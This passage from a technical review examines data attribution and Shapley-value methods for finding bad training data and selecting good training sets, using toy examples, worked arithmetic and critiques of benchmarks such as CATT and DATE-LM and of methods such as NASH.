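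They also found that gradients separate natural errors from good data only weakly. Early in training, the gradients of 56.7% of the confirmed errors and 37.0% of clean records opposed the direction in which the model later moved. In-Run values rely on a similar comparison, but with the validation gradient. If 15% of the records were faulty, a filter that flagged every opposing gradient would flag about four clean records for each faulty one. Adding up many steps should improve on this, but none of these studies tested In-Run values on human labeling errors.

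### A test with known sources

Another way to get a reliable answer is to teach a model invented facts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on facts such as a function that always returns the same made-up word. Only the documents that state a fact can have taught it to the model, so a good method should rank them first when the model uses that fact. This benchmark, CATT, tests whether a method can trace an answer to its sources, not whether it can find harmful examples. None of the methods tested was a Shapley method, but several use the same gradient products as In-Run values.

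Yu and colleagues varied how many documents state each fact, from 1 to 50, and measured what share of these documents each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents rose, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, an influence function. Most other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question lowered TRAK's share to nearly zero. BM25, a word-matching formula used in search engines, still did well because each fact contained distinctive words.

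The cause was mostly how the methods combine the tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the usual score averages them with all the others. The standard loss makes this worse, because the gradient for a token includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Once the model has learned the fact and p is 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size, so the most relevant tokens barely affect the score.

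Yu and colleagues removed the factor by changing the loss used for scoring, and then averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With 50 documents per fact and the imitation documents included, the plain gradient dot product recovered 1% of the right documents. The two changes raised this to 30% and 35% separately, and to 100% together. On an outside benchmark, they deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the related facts fell by 8% when TRAK used the original loss and by 40% when it used the new one.

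The same factor helps explain why gradient methods find planted label errors so easily. A model that has learned the task gives a flipped label a low probability, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the example's gradient is large. The gradient is smaller for an ambiguous label, where p is nearer to a half, and almost zero for a correct label the model already expects. In-Run values may avoid some of the problem that CATT exposes, because they use the gradient from when the model trains on an example, often before it has learned the fact. But they still average over all of a document's tokens, so a long answer with one wrong number could get an unremarkable value.

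## Do the highest-valued examples make a good training set?

Choosing a good training set is harder than finding bad data, because the chosen examples have to work well together. Top-m selection keeps the m examples with the highest values, which gives the set of m examples with the largest sum of values. That set is the best one only if sets with larger sums also produce models with higher scores.

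### How copies crowd out useful examples

Suppose a spam filter has ten validation emails. Five are legitimate, three contain a common scam, one contains a rare scam, and one contains a scam that the filter never catches. Training emails A and B are copies of the common scam, and C is an example of the rare one. The accuracies are:

| Training set | ∅ | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
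| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A adds 0.3 to accuracy if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 0.15, and B's is the same. C always adds 0.1, so that is its value. If we can keep only two emails, top-m selection picks A and B and reaches an accuracy of 0.8, while A and C would reach 0.9. A random pair would average 0.867, so choosing the highest-valued emails does worse here than choosing at random.

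The values are correct, since A does add more than C on average. But A's average includes the orders in which B comes first and makes A redundant, whether or not B ends up in the chosen set. Without B, emails A and C together raise accuracy by 0.4, although their values add up to only 0.25.

Trying every possible set is infeasible for all but tiny problems, as there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples out of 100. A greedy search needs far fewer models. At each step, it tries adding each remaining example and keeps the one that gives the highest score. Choosing 100 of 500 examples this way takes about 45,000 training runs, less than a fifth of the 250,000 needed to sample 500 orders. However, each step compares hundreds of models whose scores may differ by less than the seed noise, so the example it keeps often has the highest score only by chance.

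### Identical values, different best pairs

A cleverer way of using the values can't solve the problem in general, as Wang and colleagues proved in their 2024 study of data selection. They imagine someone who knows only the list of Shapley values and has to decide which of two sets, S₁ or S₂, gives the better model. The decision rule can be anything, including a random one. They measure it by two probabilities:

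- the probability of choosing S₁ when S₁ is at least as good
- the probability of choosing S₂ when S₂ is better

Each probability is for the utility function on which the rule does worst. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, for a total of 1, and the theorem is that no rule can get a higher total.

In their example, three organizations, 1, 2 and 3, hold training data, and the validation set has equal numbers of three kinds of cases. In one version, each organization has data on a different kind. In the other, organizations 1 and 2 have data on the same two kinds, and organization 3 has data on the remaining one.

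| Training set | ∅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Overlapping data | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With separate data, every organization always adds 1/3, so each has a value of 1/3. With overlapping data, organization 3 still always adds 1/3. Organization 1 adds 2/3 when it comes before organization 2 and nothing when it comes after, which also averages 1/3, and the same goes for organization 2. All pairs are equally good when the data are separate, but when they overlap, the pair without organization 3 is worse than the others. Because the values are the same in both cases, someone who sees only the values can't tell which case applies.

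The proof uses the difference between the two rows, which is a game that scores 1/3 when a set contains exactly one of organizations 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. Whichever of the two comes first adds 1/3 and the other removes it. Each is equally likely to come first, so all the values in this game are zero. Adding any multiple of this game to a utility function changes the scores but not the values. A training set of n examples has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets to score but only n values, so there are many such games, and adding the right one can reverse which of two sets scores higher. Tian and colleagues give a family of three-player games in which every value is zero and the three pairs can have any scores.

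This is a worst-case result over all utility functions, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce, so it doesn't show how often top-m selection fails in practice. The proof also adds as large a multiple of a zero-value game as it needs, which can push scores outside the 0-to-1 range of accuracy. For accuracy, some lists of values do settle the comparison. If v(∅) = 0 and one example has a value of 1 while all the others have 0, that example must add 1 to every subset it joins, which fixes every score.

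### Data for which the top values work

Wang and colleagues also describe two situations in which top-m selection finds the best set. In the first, the dataset contains k clean examples and some bad ones, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the training set. The k highest-valued examples are then the best set of size k, because any other set of k examples can be turned into the clean set by swapping its bad examples for clean ones, and no swap lowers the score. This explains why the values work well on data with many wrong labels, but it covers only one set size. When selecting fewer than k examples, top-m selection would still favor clean ones, but they might be near copies of one another.

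The other situation covers every set size. It requires a utility function of the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

where each example has a fixed weight wᵢ, the sum runs over the examples in S, and f is an increasing function. Replacing an example with one of higher weight then never lowers the score, so the values rank the examples by weight.

Some classifiers that predict by weighted vote have this form, as long as the score covers only one validation example. Each training example votes for or against the correct label, and the prediction is right when the votes for that label outweigh the votes against it. The score usually loses this form when it is averaged over several validation examples. In the spam example, A would need a higher weight than C because A alone scores higher than C alone, but C would need a higher weight than A because B and C together score higher than B and A together.

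Real utility functions rarely match the formula exactly, so Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how closely they match it. They fit a function of this form, with a small neural network for f, to the subset scores already collected for estimating the values, then check its error on unseen subsets. The error divided by the variance of the scores is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a fit no better than always predicting the average score. The check requires no new training runs on the data.

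### Tests with flipped labels

They tested these ideas with logistic regression on seven datasets, using 200 training and 2,000 validation examples from each. For each dataset they estimated the values from 40,000 utility samples, enough for 200 random orders of the training examples. As a baseline they drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and best scores.

On data without flipped labels, top-m selection did about as well as the average random set, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse, and much worse than the best random set. With many flipped labels, it matched or beat the best random set. A small neural network gave similar results. Sampling error may explain part of the failure on clean data, because 200 orders may be too few to rank examples with similar values. The researchers also tested selection on the validation set that defined the values, which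 probably makes all the selected sets look somewhat better than they would on new data.

Wang and colleagues tested the fitting error as a warning sign. They made 200 versions of each dataset, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped, and selected 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the data. The lower the fitting error, the closer top-m selection came to the best set. When the error was high, the results varied widely. But flipping labels probably both improves the fit and makes selection easier, so the share of flipped labels could explain much of this relationship. The researchers say the check is less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields.

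They also prove a limit on the fitting error that applies when similar subsets have similar scores. Draw a random subset, then switch each example in or out with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and let r be the correlation between the scores of the two subsets. The error of the best fit is at most

(1 − r) / (1 − ρ²)

This limit is too loose to be useful in practice. The correlation r can never exceed ρ, and it equals ρ when the utility function is a plain sum of weights. The formula then gives a limit of 1/(1 + ρ), which is at least 0.77 for the values of ρ in the experiments (0 to 0.3), even though a plain sum has a fitting error of zero. The experiments are better evidence for the connection, since subsets with more stable scores had lower fitting errors.

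### Choosing film reviews for BERT

A different group, the Wang and colleagues who developed FreeShap, tested top-m selection when fine-tuning BERT on the MR film reviews. They computed values on the test set and measured accuracy on a separate held-out set, which avoids the overlap in the logistic-regression tests. The table gives the gain in accuracy over BERT with no fine-tuning:

| Share of the data | FreeShap | Random | TracIn | Representer points | Influence function |
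|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1951 | 0.1970 | 0.1370 | 0.1182 | 0.0272 |
| 4% | 0.2111 | 0.1951 | 0.1904 | 0.1351 | 0.0647 |
| 6% | 0.2148 | 0.2073 | 0.2008 | 0.1388 | 0.0393 |
| 8% | 0.2167 | 0.2017 | 0.1548 | 0.0619 | 0.0647 |
| 10% | 0.2223 | 0.1529 | 0.1970 | 0.1238 | 0.0750 |

FreeShap did slightly worse than random selection with 2% of the data and better with every larger share. The gap was largest at 10%, mainly because random selection did badly there. Random selection gained less from 10% of the reviews than from 2%, which suggests an unlucky draw or training run.

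The figures are consistent with a held-out set of 1,066 reviews. For a set of that size, the differences between FreeShap and random selection are −2, 17, 8, 16 and 74 reviews, and the accuracy of a single model has a standard error of about 13 reviews. Only the last difference is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it depends on the weak result for random selection. FreeShap's lead over the other three methods is more convincing, because those methods did worse than random selection in 14 of 15 comparisons.

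### The curvature of the utility function

In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for the best order in which to add the data, rather than the best set of a fixed size. They judge an order by its average score over all set sizes. In the spam example, adding the data in order of value (A, B, C) gives an average of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.833. The order A, C, B averages 0.867, the best possible.

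They find the best order by working backward from the full set. Let V(S) be the largest total score that one can still collect after choosing S. It is 0 for the full set, and for any smaller set

V(S) = max over i of [v(S ∪ {i}) + V(S ∪ {i})]

The best example to add next is the one that gives the maximum. Finding it requires a score for every subset, so it takes as much computation as exact Shapley values. An order that is best on average also may not contain the best set of every size.

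Ranking by Data Shapley simplifies this procedure in two ways. It replaces the utility function with a sum of the examples' fixed values, and it picks the best next example without looking further ahead. Each example adds the same amount to the sum whatever is already in the set, so the best next example is always the remaining one with the highest value.

The quality of these shortcuts depends on how fast an example's contribution shrinks, which Chi and colleagues measure by the curvature

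c = 1 − min over i of [what i adds to all the other data / what i adds to the empty set]

If the utility function is a plain sum, c is 0. If no example ever lowers the score and returns diminish, selecting the m highest-valued examples achieves at least (1 − c)² of the best gain possible with m examples. For instance, if every example keeps at least 90% of its initial contribution, c is at most 0.1 and the selection achieves at least 81% of the best gain.

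The guarantee is very weak for ordinary training data. In the spam example, A adds 0.3 to the empty set and nothing to the other two emails, so c is 1 and the guarantee is zero. A single exact copy is enough to make it zero. The guarantee is weak even without copies, because Covert and colleagues found that contributions shrink roughly in inverse proportion to subset size, or faster. If that holds from the first example on, an example in a set of 1,000 keeps about a thousandth of its initial contribution, and (1 − c)² is about one in a million. Top-m selection may still work, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect it to.

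Chi and colleagues propose another surrogate for the utility function. It is built on a bipartite graph, preserves diminishing returns, and allows fast greedy selection. They report substantial improvements over existing methods on small benchmarks and on fine-tuning data for language models.

### NASH: a separate value for each validation example

Tian and colleagues try to fix the selection step without changing the values. They argue that a single number per example hides what the example is good for. In one dataset they found two training examples with the same Data Shapley value, but the correlation between their values for individual validation examples was only 0.176. Their method, NASH, short for "Non-linear Aggregation of SHapley-informative components", keeps these separate values:

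1. For every validation example, compute the Shapley values of all the training examples.
2. Start with an empty set, and keep a running total for each validation example of the values of the training examples chosen so far.
3. Add the training example that most increases the sum, over all validation examples, of −exp(−λ × total).
4. Repeat step 3 until the set has m examples.

Step 1 needs no additional training because accuracy is an average over validation examples. In step 3, the exponential curve flattens as a total grows, so raising an already high total brings little benefit. If the curve were a straight line, NASH would be the same as top-m selection.

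In the spam example, A and B each have a value of 1/2 for the three common-scam emails, and C has a value of 1 for the rare one. With λ = 2, A would add 1.90 to the sum and C would add 0.86, so NASH picks A first. B would then add 0.70 and C would still add 0.86, so NASH picks C next and reaches the best accuracy, 0.9. With λ = 1, it would pick B instead and reach 0.8. The choice of λ matters in a small example like this, but Tian and colleagues found that NASH beat top-m selection over a wide range of settings.

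NASH assumes that each training example either only helps or only harms a given validation example. Adding a helpful one, for instance, can turn a wrong prediction right but never a right one wrong. Under this assumption, training sets that get the validation example right tend to have higher totals than sets that get it wrong, so a threshold on the total should predict the outcome. The thresholds are unknown, so NASH uses the exponential curve to model the probability that a total has passed its threshold.

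Tian and colleagues checked the assumption with logistic regression on wind data, sampling 10,000 marginal contributions for each pair of a training and a validation example. The median training example violated it 0.025% of the time and the worst one 0.16%. These rates are low, but a single example seldom changes a prediction, so a better test would count violations only among the contributions that change one.

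Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than they present it. The theorem limits the probability that a threshold predicts wrongly to

exp(−γ² / (8V + (4/3) φ_max γ))

where γ is the gap between the average totals of successful and unsuccessful sets, V is the variance of the total, and φ_max is the largest value in size. For choosing 400 of 2,000 examples, with γ = 0.25, V = 0.0109 and φ_max = 0.0105, they report a limit of about 0.004. Those inputs actually give 0.50, which is little better than a coin flip. With values spread evenly between −0.002 and 0.003, the limit would be about 0.0001, so the guarantee is useful only when the values are small compared with the gap. The proof also treats the training examples as independent after sorting the sets by outcome, which makes them dependent. The case for NASH therefore rests on its experiments.

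Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples with 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds. Nearly all the computation is spent on the Shapley values, and NASH can use any estimator for them. When no value is negative, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the largest possible sum in step 3. This guarantee doesn't apply when the harmful examples are included, but greedy selection still reached much higher sums than 100,000 random sets did.

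Tian and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MR and MRPC and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on RTE, using values from FreeShap. They plot the accuracies but don't list them. In these three settings and three with logistic regression, NASH beat both random selection and top-m selection by Data Shapley at every subset size. On the language tasks, it also beat top-m selection with influence functions, TracIn and representer points. Data Shapley did well on its own in two of the three language settings, which Tian and colleagues attribute to uneven data quality. When they flipped labels in the BERT experiments, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, but NASH stayed ahead of both.

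NASH also improved selection with Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. Values that give more weight to small subsets worked well for choosing small sets, while those that give more weight to large subsets did poorly at every size, even with NASH.

These results are encouraging, but Tian and colleagues measure success by validation accuracy, apparently on the same examples that supplied the values. NASH uses thousands of numbers per training example instead of one, so it can fit those validation examples more easily than top-m selection can, and some of its lead could disappear on new data. The paper also doesn't compare NASH with methods that deliberately choose varied examples, which would be natural competitors because top-m selection's main weakness is that it picks similar ones.

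### Choosing instructions for Llama 3

The strongest check on whether attribution scores are worth computing for fine-tuning is to compare them with simple baselines on a larger model. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behavior to its training data, makes this comparison. Each method chose examples from a varied pool of instructions and answers, using a few examples of the target task as a reference. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on the top-scoring examples. The targets were MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

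| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1 |
| Rep-Sim (similar internal representations) | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6 |
| RDS+ (a weighted version of Rep-Sim) | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |
| Grad Sim (similar gradients) | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11 |
| LESS (a gradient method for choosing instructions) | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |

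Neither gradient method beat the random average on any task, although they took the most computation. RDS+ did best on MMLU and BBH, but it beat the random average by only 2.2 and 1.3 points, and the three random selections differed from each other by 1.0 to 1.5 points on each task. With one result per method, the table is better evidence against the gradient methods than for RDS+.

None of these methods computes Shapley values, but some are related to In-Run values. A first-order In-Run value is a dot product of two gradients, summed over the steps of a run. Grad Sim compares the same kind of gradients but divides by their lengths, so only their directions matter. LESS also compares directions. The plain dot product would be closest to an In-Run value, but Jiao and colleagues didn't run it on this task.

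They did test the dot product on two other tasks, where it did worse than Grad Sim with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first was finding a few unsafe examples among ordinary conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the dot product scored 0.37, Grad Sim 0.57 and Rep-Sim 0.99. The second was tracing facts to the training texts the model learned them from. The dot product's top 50 texts included 23% of the right ones, and Grad Sim's included 63%. The dot product may do worse because a few examples with very large gradients dominate it. These results give little reason to expect In-Run values to select instructions better than Grad Sim, but they don't rule it out, because an In-Run value adds up many training steps and these scores don't.

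### What attribution has to beat

Jiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on selected web text and averaged its accuracy on seven tasks. When the model had already trained for 30,000 steps, the average was 49.83% with random text, 50.26% with text chosen by Grad Sim and 50.63% with text chosen by a classifier that rates how educational a page is. Grad Sim took 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier took 1.07 times as much. To avoid choosing near copies, the researchers added random noise to the scores before selecting the highest-scoring text. Too much or too little noise could make the selected text worse than random text.

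Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, propose a stricter test for these methods. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from, because what a model needs next depends on what it already knows. Text that taught an ability early on may add nothing later, and text that didn't help at first may become useful once the model has learned the basics. The documents that have had the most influence so far may therefore not be the best ones to train on next. Matlin and colleagues also warn that adding up the scores of many documents doesn't give the effect of the whole group, a weakness that top-m selection shares.

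They think attribution is more useful for explanation. A developer would use it to find a property that makes text valuable, then filter new data for that property without computing more scores. They illustrate the difference with a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by 10% at most. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary language. Common function words and isolated odd tokens had inflated many of the document scores. Targeting only the 2% of tokens that mattered cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

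The proposed test compares such a filter with less computationally intensive methods, such as classifiers or filters based on how predictable a text is, on data not used to find the property. Every method gets the same total computation, including any used to discover the property. Matlin and colleagues have not run this comparison, but they state in advance that their position fails if filters derived from attribution don't outperform the other methods. Counting the computation used for discovery makes a large difference. In the GPT-2 experiment with In-Run values, the valuation run took eight times as many steps as the next model saved by training on the cleaned data.
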